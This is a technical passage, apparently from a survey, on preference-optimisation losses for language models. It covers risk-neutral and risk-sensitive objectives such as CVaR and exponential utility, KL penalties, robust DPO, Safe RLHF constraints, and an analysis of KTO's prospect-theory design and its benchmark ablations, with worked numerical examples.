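Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each loss a suitable range of β, for example 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3 to 3 for both SimPO and its own variant of DPO, and sets the learning rate separately by method and model. But DPO has only three values of β to try, while the new variant has up to 15 combinations (three values of β and five of a second parameter). With noisy benchmarks, the best of 15 runs tends to look better than the best of three even if the methods are equally good. Repeating the winning runs with new random seeds and scoring them on prompts not used for tuning would remove most of this advantage.

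Even with well-tuned losses, training may stop at different distances from the reference model. One method may then score higher at its best β only because it happened to stop nearer the distance at which quality peaks. To control for this, researchers can save checkpoints throughout training, measure each one's KL divergence on answers the policy itself generates, and compare the methods' quality at the same divergence. Tang and colleagues did this and found that most of the apparent differences between losses disappeared. If one policy generates longer answers, the comparison should use KL divergence per answer as well as per token, because the two can rank the policies differently.

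Policies trained with different forms of penalty can have the same KL divergence but very different probability ratios. One policy might raise an answer's probability from 10% to 21%, and another might raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 0.7%. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.055, but the coverage coefficient C is 1.1 for the first and 50 for the second. Comparisons of KL with χ² or Rényi penalties should therefore include C, or the largest probability ratios, as well as KL divergence.

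## What risk-neutral and risk-sensitive mean for a language model

The penalised objectives described so far are risk-neutral because, apart from the penalty for drift, they depend only on the average reward of a policy's answers. But a language model samples its answers, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Two policies with the same average reward can fail at very different rates. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise the risk-neutral criterion for ignoring everything about the distribution of rewards except the mean.

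Suppose a steady policy always receives a reward of 0.5 on a given prompt. A variable policy receives 1 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1, so its mean reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A risk-neutral objective ranks the variable policy higher. If a reward of −3 represents dangerous medical advice, many developers would choose the steady policy.

### Three risk-sensitive scores

The oldest approach applies a curved utility function U to each reward r and maximises the average of U(r) instead of the average of r. The objective is risk-averse if the curve flattens as rewards rise, because a loss then lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and risk-seeking if the curve steepens. For example, with U(r) = √(r + 3), a reward of −3 has utility 0 and a reward of 1 has utility 2. The variable policy then averages 1.8 and the steady one scores √3.5, or about 1.87, which reverses the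 ranking in favour of the steady policy.

Economists express such a score in units of reward by using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that would have the same utility as the gamble. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) write it as U⁻¹(E[U(r)]) in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*. For the variable policy it is 1.8² − 3 = 0.24, which is 0.36 below the mean. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, bends the curve in opposite directions for gains and losses.

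Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction q of outcomes. It equals the mean at q = 1 and approaches the worst possible reward as q shrinks towards zero. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compute it from the formula

CVaR_q = max over η of { η − (1/q) × E[max(0, η − r)] }.

Here η is a threshold, and the second term penalises rewards below it. For the variable policy with q = 0.2, the best threshold is 1. One answer in ten falls short by 4, so the average shortfall is 0.4 and the score is 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1. This is the average reward of the worst fifth of answers, half of which have a reward of −3 and half a reward of 1.

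Liu and colleagues also give a simpler definition, the average of all rewards at or below the threshold. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives the same one. This simpler definition is exact when rewards vary continuously. In this example, however, every answer is at or below the threshold of 1, so it would return the ordinary mean of 0.6. The difference matters for tasks with only a few possible rewards, such as problems marked right or wrong.

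Improving answers outside the tail does not raise CVaR. With q = 0.1, the variable policy scores −3 whether its good answers earn 1 or 100. Spectral risk measures, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, rank the outcomes and average them with more weight on worse ones. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction q gives CVaR. An even blend of the mean and CVaR at q = 0.2 would score the variable policy at −0.2, and improving its good answers would still raise that score.

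Exponential utility uses a smooth weighting controlled by a risk parameter κ:

(1/κ) × log E[exp(κ × r)].

The exponential score (1/κ) log E[e^(κr)], where r is the reward, is risk-averse when κ is below 0 and risk-seeking when κ is above 0. It approaches the mean reward as κ approaches 0, the maximum as κ goes to infinity, and the minimum as κ goes to minus infinity (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*). At κ = −1, a policy that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1 scores −log(0.9 × e⁻¹ + 0.1 × e³), or about −0.85.

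For κ near zero, the score is approximately the mean plus κ/2 times the variance. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) derives this approximation. The variance here is 1.44. At κ = −0.1 the approximation gives 0.53, close to the exact 0.52, but at κ = −1 it gives −0.12, far above the exact −0.85. A penalty on variance can therefore give far too little weight to rare, severe failures.

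| Score | Steady policy | Variable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Certainty equivalent, U(r) = √(r + 3) | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| CVaR, q = 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Exponential utility, κ = −1 | 0.5 | −0.85 |
| Exponential utility, κ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to CVaR and to exponential utility, so it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) value this property because reward models often have no natural zero. Doubling every reward doubles CVaR and also preserves its rankings. Under exponential utility, doubling every reward has the same effect on rankings as doubling κ, so a value of κ, like a value of β, means little without the reward scale.

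### Which outcomes the score covers

These formulas are computed over a set of possible outcomes, and papers choose different sets. Jiang and colleagues compute exponential utility over the answers to a single prompt, then average the results over prompts. Liu and colleagues do the same with CVaR. Chaudhary and colleagues instead sample answers to many prompts and train on those with the lowest returns, so the tail is pooled across prompts and answers. Their algorithm ranks the whole batch together, although Liu and colleagues later described the method as an average of per-prompt CVaRs.

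In an example with two equally common prompts, answers to the benign prompt always get a reward of 1, while answers to the hazardous prompt get −3 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. With q = 0.2, the worst fifth of all answers are all failures on the hazardous prompt, so the pooled CVaR is −3. Calculated separately, the CVaR is 1 for the benign prompt and −3 for the hazardous one, which gives an average of −1. In the formula, pooling uses one threshold η for all prompts, whereas the per-prompt version uses a separate threshold for each.

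The two versions can also respond to different improvements:

| Policy | Pooled CVaR | Average of per-prompt CVaRs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | −1 |
| Hazardous failures halved, to 20% | −1 | −1 |
| Benign prompt now earns −1 in 20% of answers | −3 | −2 |

Halving the failures on the hazardous prompt still leaves the worst fifth of its responses full of failures, so the per-prompt score does not change. The pooled score does not reflect the damage to the benign prompt because failures on the hazardous prompt still fill the tail. A developer has reason to pool if the main aim is fewer disasters overall, and to score each prompt separately if the aim is a minimum standard on every prompt.

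The pooled value of a risk-averse score of either kind is never higher than the average of its per-prompt values. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (Ramezani and Englard, 2025) proves the corresponding inequality for exponential losses in flow matching, a method for training models that turn noise into data. In the two-prompt case, exponential utility with κ = −1 is −1.46 when pooled and −0.56 when averaged over prompts. Pooled results are therefore not comparable with results averaged over prompts, even at the same q or κ.

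Pooling also requires rewards to be comparable across prompts. Preference pairs don't ensure this, because they leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Subtracting 5 from every reward on the benign prompt changes no predicted preference, but the pooled CVaR becomes −4 and its tail now contains only answers to the benign prompt. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs also falls, but by the same 2.5 points for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Pooling is safer when a classifier scores every text on a common scale, as the sentiment and toxicity classifiers did in Chaudhary and colleagues' tests.

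Some methods compute risk over other outcomes. Zhang and colleagues apply a nested risk measure, which builds up the score one token at a time, to what might follow the next token. Zou and colleagues compute risk over the ratings that different people would give the same answer, and use it to choose among answers that a model has already written. If half the raters give an answer 5 and half give it 2, its mean is 3.5 but its exponential utility at κ = −1 is 2.64, so it would rank below an answer that everyone rates 3. Since few answers have many human ratings, Zou and colleagues mostly estimate the disagreement from a reward model's scores on slightly altered inputs.

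Others apply the same mathematics to training examples, with the loss on each example in place of the reward. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) shows that exponential weighting can raise or lower the influence of outliers, depending on the sign of the exponent. If the weights are proportional to exp(loss), a preference pair with a loss of 2 counts 6.7 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. The extra weight helps if the higher-loss pair represents a neglected group of users, but hurts if its label is wrong. This kind of training controls which examples the policy fits well, but a policy that fits all its examples may still occasionally write a terrible answer.

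### When risk attitude changes the best policy

A language model adds each token it chooses to the text, so with a fixed prompt and reward model, the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. A policy that always gave the highest-reward answer would have the best possible mean reward, CVaR and exponential utility. Risk attitude changes the best policy only when something prevents the model from always giving that answer, such as the KL penalty or the model's limited capacity. Risk attitude can also change how training proceeds before it reaches an optimum.

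The table shows the effect of the penalty for two answers with rewards 1 and 0. It lists how often the best policy gives the answer with reward 1 when the objective is exponential utility minus the KL divergence, with β = 1.

| Reference model gives the good answer | κ = −2 (risk-averse) | κ = 0 (risk-neutral) | κ = 2 (risk-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 15% | 23% | 27% |
| 90% of the time | 99.5% | 96.1% | 93.4% |

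Risk aversion is the most effective of the three at removing failures that are already rare, cutting them from 10% to 0.5%. It does worst on the prompt where success is rare, because a few more successes barely change a score dominated by failures and so don't justify much drift from the reference model. Risk-seeking has the opposite pattern, which suggests using it to find rare successes and risk aversion to reduce rare failures.

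The placement of the penalty also affects which answers fall in the tail. In the table, the penalty is subtracted after the risk-sensitive score is computed. Liu and colleagues instead apply CVaR to each answer's reward minus β × log(π / π_ref), so an answer with a good reward can still enter the tail if the policy has made it much more likely. At β = 0.5, an answer with reward 1 whose probability has risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, counts as 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

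### How the KL penalty produces an exponential utility

Ordinary KL-regularised training has a hidden connection to exponential utility. On a given prompt, the closed-form optimum earns an objective value of β log Z, the best that any policy can achieve. Written out, that value is

β × log E[exp(r / β)], averaged over the reference model's answers.

This is the exponential utility of the reference model's rewards with κ = 1/β. In the earlier example, the reference model receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.1. The best achievable value is about 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1. This value approaches the maximum reward of 1 as β falls and the mean as β rises.

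Ordinary training scores a policy by its own mean reward and its KL divergence, so it is not risk-seeking about the answers the policy produces. The average in the formula is over the reference model's answers, and variety among them is useful because training can make the higher-reward ones more likely.

Suppose a tenth of the reference model's answers each earn a reward of 0.6. In another tenth, 90% earn 1 and 10% earn −3. One policy draws only from the first group and another only from the second, each keeping the reference model's proportions within its group. Both policies have a mean reward of 0.6 and a KL divergence of log 10 from the reference model, so the objective scores them equally at every β. A risk-seeking objective would favour the second policy, even though 10% of its answers earn −3.

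Nass and colleagues find the same exponential formula in relative entropy policy search, a robot-learning method that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. They call the method risk-seeking by construction. The key difference they identify is that a risk-sensitive gradient needs samples from the current policy, whereas relative entropy policy search uses samples from a separate distribution. The term "risk-seeking" fits how the method weights those samples, but it doesn't apply to KL-regularised language-model training, where the gradient at the starting point is the gradient of average reward because the KL penalty has zero gradient there.

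### Risk aversion as a worst case

Exponential utility can also be written as a best or worst case over alternative distributions. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, state the result for costs. For rewards whose actual distribution is P, it becomes

- κ > 0: max over Q of { E_Q[r] − (1/κ) × KL(Q ‖ P) }
- κ < 0: min over Q of { E_Q[r] + (1/|κ|) × KL(Q ‖ P) }.

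For positive κ, this is the KL-regularised training problem, with P as the reference model and Q as the policy. Training replaces P with Q, whereas a risk-seeking score is calculated using the favourable Q while the policy continues to sample from P.

For negative κ, the imagined distribution Q is unfavourable, and the KL term limits how bad it can be. For the variable policy at κ = −1, the worst Q raises the chance of failure from 10% to 86%. The mean reward under Q is −2.43 and the KL divergence is 1.58, which add up to the score of −0.85 calculated earlier. CVaR has a similar form, but Q can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q. With q = 0.2 the limit is five, so the chance of failure can rise from 10% to 50%, which gives a CVaR of −1.

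This connects risk aversion to distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable distribution near the one in the data. Robust methods usually limit how far Q can be from the data distribution, while exponential utility penalises that distance. Bhole and colleagues point out that the two agree when the penalty's strength is chosen so that Q lies exactly at the limit.

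### Robustness, safety constraints and a stronger penalty

Risk aversion and robustness share this mathematics but address different problems. Risk aversion takes the probabilities as known and gives extra weight to bad outcomes, while robustness allows for the probabilities or the rewards being wrong. If a policy always gives an answer with a reward of 1, its rewards have no spread, so CVaR and exponential utility both equal 1 at every setting. The policy could still do badly if the reward model's score for that answer were wrong.

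Robust versions of DPO guard against different changes in the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the loss under the worst distribution of preference data near the training set. They are concerned with models trained on data from people who mostly prefer one kind of answer and then used by people who prefer another. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) covers changes in the mix of prompts, and *TPO* (2026) treats shifts in labels, prompts and groups separately. None of the three methods directly penalises an occasional bad answer on a familiar prompt.

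The ordinary KL penalty already provides some robustness to errors in the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximising reward minus the penalty is the same as maximising reward after an imagined opponent has lowered it in the way that most harms the policy. The opponent subtracts β × log(π / π_ref), so the answers whose probability training has raised by the largest factor lose the most reward.

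When the reference model gives the good answer 10% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives it 23% of the time. The opponent then cuts the good answer's reward from 1 to 0.16 and raises the poor answer's from 0 to 0.16. Because the two rewards are now equal, changing the policy further would not increase its expected reward.

The resulting guarantee covers any set of reductions for which the average of exp(reduction / β) over the reference model's answers is at most 1. At β = 1, the guarantee covers a loss of at most 13.8 points for an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million. This is why the KL penalty failed against the nonsensical answer discussed earlier, which a flawed reward model had scored 20 points too high.

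Safety constraints are another distinct approach. As *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes, risk-sensitive methods can put risk into the objective or into a constraint. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls cost. Chittepu and colleagues write its problem as

maximise E[reward] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[cost] ≤ τ.

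The constraint stops the policy from raising average harm above τ to become more helpful, but it is still risk-neutral about harm. Chaudhary and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, object that very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If 96% of a policy's answers have a cost of −1 and 4% have a cost of 20, the average is −0.16 and the policy passes a limit of zero, while a policy whose answers all have a cost of 0.1 fails. If the limit applied to the mean cost of the worst 4% of answers instead, both policies would fail, the first with a mean of 20 and the second with 0.1.

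Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. They aim for first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new policy's costs are no higher than the reference model's at any rank, from the mildest answer to the worst. For training, they relax this to a requirement that the total improvement across ranks, without subtracting deteriorations, exceed a set amount. If the reference model always has a cost of 1, a policy with a cost of 0 in 90% of answers and 10 in the rest has a total improvement of 0.9, despite its much worse tail. They also propose giving more weight to the highest-cost ranks, which makes improvements there count for more but still ignores deteriorations.

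A stronger KL penalty, sometimes treated as the cautious choice, limits good changes as well as bad ones. Where the reference model fails 10% of the time, the best risk-neutral policy fails 3.9% of the time at β = 1 and 6.3% at β = 2, because the stronger penalty preserves more of the reference model's failures. Keeping β at 1 and setting κ = −2 lowers the failure rate to 0.5%, but moves the policy further from the reference model.

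## A loss built on prospect theory, tested on knowledge, maths, code and reasoning prompts

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is a training loss based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the loss in *KTO* and also trained a version they called risk-neutral. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, standard KTO scored 53% and the risk-neutral version 6%. The two losses differ in more than risk sensitivity, so the gap may not be due to risk sensitivity alone.

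### How people value gains and losses

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how much certain money they would accept in place of a gamble. In 1992 they summarised the answers with a value function:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^a if z is at least z₀, and −λ × (z₀ − z)^a if z is below z₀.

People judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss from a reference point z₀, such as what they have now. The exponent a has a median of 0.88 across people, so each extra dollar matters slightly less the further the outcome is from z₀. This curvature makes people risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. The loss-aversion factor λ has a median of 2.25, so a loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

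Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that wins $100 with probability 80% and loses $100 otherwise. Its average payout is $60, but most people would give it up for far less. With the median parameters, its value is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 2.25 × 57.5, or about 20, the same as a certain $30. Without loss aversion, the equivalent certain payment would be $56, so the curvature accounts for only about $4 of the $30 discount. A certain loss of $50 has a value of −70 and a 50% chance of losing $100 has a value of −65, so a typical person would take the gamble.

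Prospect theory also has a weighting function, because people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out of KTO on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution of answers.

### From money to answers

KTO needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable, which is cheaper to collect than preference pairs. Developers who already have pairs can split each one into a desirable and an undesirable answer.

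In place of money, KTO uses the log-ratio ρ = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how far training has changed an answer's probability. The loss for one answer is

- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))] if the answer is desirable
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))] if it is undesirable.

The logistic function σ replaces the power function, which was numerically unstable in training. Like the original, it flattens in both directions away from the reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss-aversion factor.

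The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Measuring it directly would mean sampling answers from the policy throughout training, which is slow, so KTO estimates z₀ from each batch:

1. Pair each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the batch.
2. Compute the log-ratio of each mismatched answer.
3. Take the average, or zero if the average is negative, and use it for the whole batch.

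The correctly matched answers would be a poor basis for the estimate, because they are often included in the dataset for being unusually good or bad. The estimate is biased, and the gradient does not pass through it. It also needs enough examples per step. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends at least four.

Suppose z₀ is 2 and β is 0.1. A desirable answer with a log-ratio of 12 is 10 above the reference point, so its value is σ(0.1 × 10) ≈ 0.73 and its loss is 0.27. If the policy made all kinds of text more likely, z₀ would rise along with the log-ratio and the loss would hardly improve.

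### What risk means in this loss

KTO applies its value function to the log-ratios of answers in the training data, whereas CVaR and exponential utility apply to the rewards of answers that a policy might give. The risk sensitivity of KTO's value function therefore determines how much weight each answer gets in training.

For desirable answers, KTO is risk-averse above the reference point and risk-seeking below it. With β = 0.1, two answers that are each 10 above the reference point have a total value of 1.46, while one at 20 above and one exactly at it total 1.38, so the even split scores higher. Below the reference point, the uneven split scores higher, because one answer at −20 and one at zero total 0.62, while two at −10 total 0.54. The loss gives no extra weight to rare, severe failures.

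The parameter β sets how quickly the value saturates. With u = ρ − z₀, the size of the gradient with respect to ρ is

λ × β × σ(βu) × (1 − σ(βu)),

where λ is the weight for the answer's label. It is largest at u = 0 and falls to half its peak at a distance of 1.76/β, which is 176 at β = 0.01, 18 at β = 0.1 and 3.5 at β = 0.5. A higher β therefore means more risk aversion in gains and more risk-seeking in losses.

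DPO makes its largest updates on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, whereas KTO's updates shrink when an answer's implied reward is far below or far above the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects the policy from mislabelled examples. They acknowledge that it can also make training ignore examples that are correct but hard, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data in that case.

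Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, the optimal KTO policy always gives the answer that the majority prefers, however small the majority. KTO therefore lacks the finite target that DPO has when judges disagree. Only the fading gradient and the end of training keep the KTO policy near the reference model.

### The 2024 ablation

In the main test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter supervised model, for one pass over UltraFeedback. They then evaluated it on four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (varied reasoning tasks).

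| Training | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 46.3 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 58.2 |
| ORPO | 47.5 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 57.1 |
| Standard KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 49.9 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 58.0 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.0 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 58.5 |
| KTO, no reference model | 51.6 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 57.5 |
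| KTO, concave everywhere | 43.2 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 58.3 |
| KTO, risk-neutral | 6.1 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 57.3 |

The risk-neutral version replaces σ with the identity function, which makes value linear. The everywhere-concave version uses log σ, as DPO's loss does. Its curve flattens for gains but stays steep for large losses, so training keeps adjusting answers that fall far below the reference point. In prospect theory's terms, this version is risk-averse for losses as well as gains.

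Standard KTO beats the risk-neutral version by 46.5 points on BBH, 11.5 on GSM8K, 2.1 on HumanEval and 1.3 on MMLU. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so sampling error is about 3.5 points and the 2.1-point difference could easily be chance. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test problems and a similar sampling error. The 11.5-point gap on GSM8K is probably real, but the scores of 40.0, 42.0 and 42.5 for DPO and the two altered versions are too close to rank.

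The methods rank differently on two other benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, standard KTO won 12.5% of comparisons, the risk-neutral version 10.3%, DPO 7.8% and the concave version 7.4%. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, standard KTO scored 31.2, below the risk-neutral version at 33.6 and DPO at 36.5. Averaged over the five benchmarks other than BBH, the risk-neutral version scores 34.4 and DPO 34.5, so BBH accounts for almost all of the risk-neutral version's apparent failure relative to DPO.

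The sweeps below change one parameter at a time from the standard settings, with λ_U fixed at 1.

| Setting | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 (standard) | 52.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| β = 0.01 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 57.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 58.3 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 57.4 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 58.5 |
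| λ_D = 2 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 58.1 |

Raising β to 0.5 lowered the GSM8K score by 8.5 points but the BBH score by less than one. Doubling λ_D lowered both scores, and halving it lowered BBH by 22 points. MMLU barely changed in any run. Each setting was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to the random seed.

### Whether risk sensitivity caused the gain

Replacing σ with the identity function removes much more than the loss's curvature. The loss becomes −βρ plus a constant for a desirable answer and βρ plus a constant for an undesirable one. The reference model and z₀ affect only the constants, so they drop out of the gradient. The gradient with respect to an answer's log-probability then has the same size for every answer throughout training. Because an undesirable answer's log-probability has no lower bound, training can always reduce the loss by suppressing that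 answer further, whereas the gain from a desirable answer stops when its probability reaches 1.

When the data come from splitting preference pairs, this loss is −βΔ. Apart from its scale, it matches the linear limit of Kruzhilov's centred loss, which was also less stable than the alternatives.

The other runs help to narrow down the cause. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered the BBH score by 3.6 points, and removing the reference model lowered it by 1.0, so neither explains a drop of 46.5 by itself. The run at β = 0.01 is more informative because its value function is nearly straight. For an answer 50 away from the reference point, the slope is still 94% of its maximum. If risk neutrality were harmful, this nearly risk-neutral run should have done badly too, but it scored 49.8 on BBH and had the highest GSM8K score of all.

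Early in training, a run at β = 0.01 should closely resemble one with the identity function. Their gradients differ in size, but Ethayarajh and colleagues used RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser that cancels most of that difference. The two runs should separate only once some log-ratios are a hundred or more away from z₀, where σ flattens at this β. The collapse therefore probably came from pushing some answers to extreme probabilities.

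The run with λ_D = 0.5 supports this explanation. It kept the S-shaped value function but gave undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, and its BBH score fell to 30.5. Heavily suppressing undesirable answers seems to lower BBH scores even when the loss saturates.

The damage may be to the format of the answers rather than to the reasoning. The risk-neutral policy still solved 42% of GSM8K problems, about as many as DPO's. Many BBH tasks are multiple choice, so even random answers in the expected format should score well above 6%. This fits what Afanasyev and Iov call "formatting collapse", which they attribute to penalising rejected answers too heavily, although they did not test KTO.

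Saturation doesn't explain all the results in the table. The concave version stops pushing on answers that are far ahead, yet it scored no better on GSM8K than the risk-neutral one. It differs from standard KTO only in that it keeps pushing on answers that are far behind. One explanation is that UltraFeedback contains wrong labels, and a policy does better if it stops trying to fit them. The benefit would then come from robustness to noise, regardless of people's attitude to losses.

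### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A clear test would vary curvature and saturation independently, using four value functions:

| Value function | Curved near z₀ | Stops pushing far from z₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in standard KTO | yes | yes |
| Identity | no | no |
| Ramp: straight up to a cutoff on each side, then flat | no | yes |
| Softened power function | yes | no |

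For the power function, a developer could use (1 + |u|)^0.88 − 1, negated for losses. This keeps prospect theory's curvature, but its slope at |u| = 1,000 is still 44% of the initial slope. If the BBH score recovered with the ramp and collapsed with the power function, saturation would be the cause. The opposite result would favour risk sensitivity as the explanation.

The ramp is risk-neutral only between its cutoffs, because an increasing function that is linear everywhere cannot be bounded. A fifth run should therefore keep the identity function and add an explicit KL penalty, which would limit drift while keeping the value function linear. Each loss would need its own learning rate and several seeds. The test should also record the log-ratios and score BBH a second time with a method that accepts a correct answer in any format.

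Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, made part of this comparison with pairwise losses. They first trained a small network to judge which of two handwritten digits was larger. The network reached 91.2% accuracy with a loss of the same S shape as KTO's, 92.2% with a ramp and 77.7% with a straight line. A straight slope did not reduce accuracy as long as the loss eventually became flat.

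Nishimori and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, leaving out the straight-line loss. The S-shaped loss had a win rate of 63.3%, the ramp 61.2% and DPO 60.3%. When they reversed 40% of the training labels, the win rates were 60.7%, 59.5% and 55.5%. The S-shaped loss's lead over DPO grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points, which supports the noise explanation for KTO's advantage over its concave version.

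A linear loss can still work if something else limits the model. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) shows mathematically that minimising such a loss amounts to training a heavily regularised support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Risk-neutral KTO has no comparable regulariser, so its collapse is weak evidence against risk-neutral training in general.

### Weights for tasks where avoiding harm matters most

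Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. The weights also depend on an answer's label, not on whether the answer is a gain or a loss, so a desirable answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its log-ratio is below the reference point.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that

(λ_D × number of desirable answers) / (λ_U × number of undesirable answers)

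lies between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, from 1 to 1.33. The balance can matter a good deal, and *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), which compares DPO, ORPO and KTO on classifying mental-health texts, warns that preference methods can be highly sensitive to the mix of classes.

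This range favours desirable answers, the reverse of human loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this is because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but report no toxicity experiment.

The effect of such a change follows from the loss. Suppose raters disagree about an answer and a share p of them call it desirable. Training raises the answer's probability only if p × λ_D is greater than (1 − p) × λ_U. This means p must be above 50% with equal weights, 69% with the human median of λ_U = 2.25 × λ_D, and 90% with λ_U = 9 × λ_D.

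A developer could use this threshold to suppress any answer that more than one rater in ten considers harmful. However, the loss treats a slightly rude answer and a dangerous one alike if both have the same label. The low BBH score at λ_D = 0.5 also suggests that extra weight on bad answers can damage other abilities.

### Later comparisons with DPO and ORPO

*Humanline* restores the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, people's distorted sense of probability. Liu and colleagues argue that this distortion helps to explain why online training usually beats offline training. They modify a loss by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and by clipping each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. Tokens with ratios outside that range stop contributing to the gradient.

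On Llama 3 8B Instruct, offline DPO and KTO with these changes matched their online versions on AlpacaEval 2. Updating the reference model produced most of the improvement, but matching the online versions also required clipping. Clipping is also a form of saturation, so the result doesn't show that the psychological explanation is right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a theory developed for money may not apply to text.

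The broadest recent comparison is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. The three tasks were:

- *Summaries.* The models learned from informal Reddit posts and then summarised news articles.
- *Helpful answers.* They learned from an engineering forum and then answered cooking questions.
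- *Safety.* They learned from prompts about cybercrime and then faced prompts about violence and physical harm.

GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and helpful answers against human-written ones, and a moderation system measured the share of safe answers. KTO used β = 0.1 and equal weights. On the cooking questions, changing the domain made little difference to any method. The table gives new-domain scores, as percentages, for Llama on summaries and for OLMo on safety. In the last row, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers for the new domain.

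| Training data | Summaries, DPO | Summaries, KTO | Safety, DPO | Safety, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-domain preferences only | 38.3 | 41.0 | 58.1 | 76.5 |
| Supervised training on both domains, then old-domain preferences | 68.5 | 55.4 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Supervised training on the new domain, then old-domain preferences | 56.8 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
| Synthetic new-domain data at both stages | 78.5 | 83.0 | 63.1 | 95.8 |

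KTO's 18-point safety lead in the first row disappears when supervised training comes first. On summaries, DPO leads by 13 points after supervised training on both domains, and KTO leads with synthetic data. KTO also over-specialises. Without supervised training, its win rate on summaries falls by 38 points from Reddit posts to news articles, and DPO's falls by 47.

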